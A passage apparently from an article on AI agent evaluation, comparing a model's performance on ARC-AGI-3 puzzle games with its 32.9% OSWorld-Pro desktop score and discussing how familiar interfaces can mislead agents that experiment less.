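An agent that does well in the games may still do poorly on a desktop. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model behind Frieder's entry, completed only 32.9% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks on unfamiliar desktops. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different harnesses and Frieder had to compress the model to fit the hardware. But the desktop tasks do require skills that the games don't, such as hitting small targets and keeping track of several programs.

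Experimenting is also safer in the games. Their rules don't change, so one careful trial can be enough to learn what a control does in a given situation, and the player can restart a level after a mistake. On a phone, pressing an unlabelled button to find out what it does may send a real message.

The altered dial app, where OK discards the alarm, would add a difficulty that ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no familiar symbols, so a player has few old habits to overcome and good reason to experiment. In the dial app, the familiar screen gives the agent reason to assume it already knows what OK does. Such habits can be hard to break, at least in older models, as the shopping agent showed when it kept writing "click" after an error message had given it the right word. Astra can clearly investigate a control when it has no idea what the control does. A game with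 deliberately misleading symbols could test whether it would also investigate one it feels sure about.
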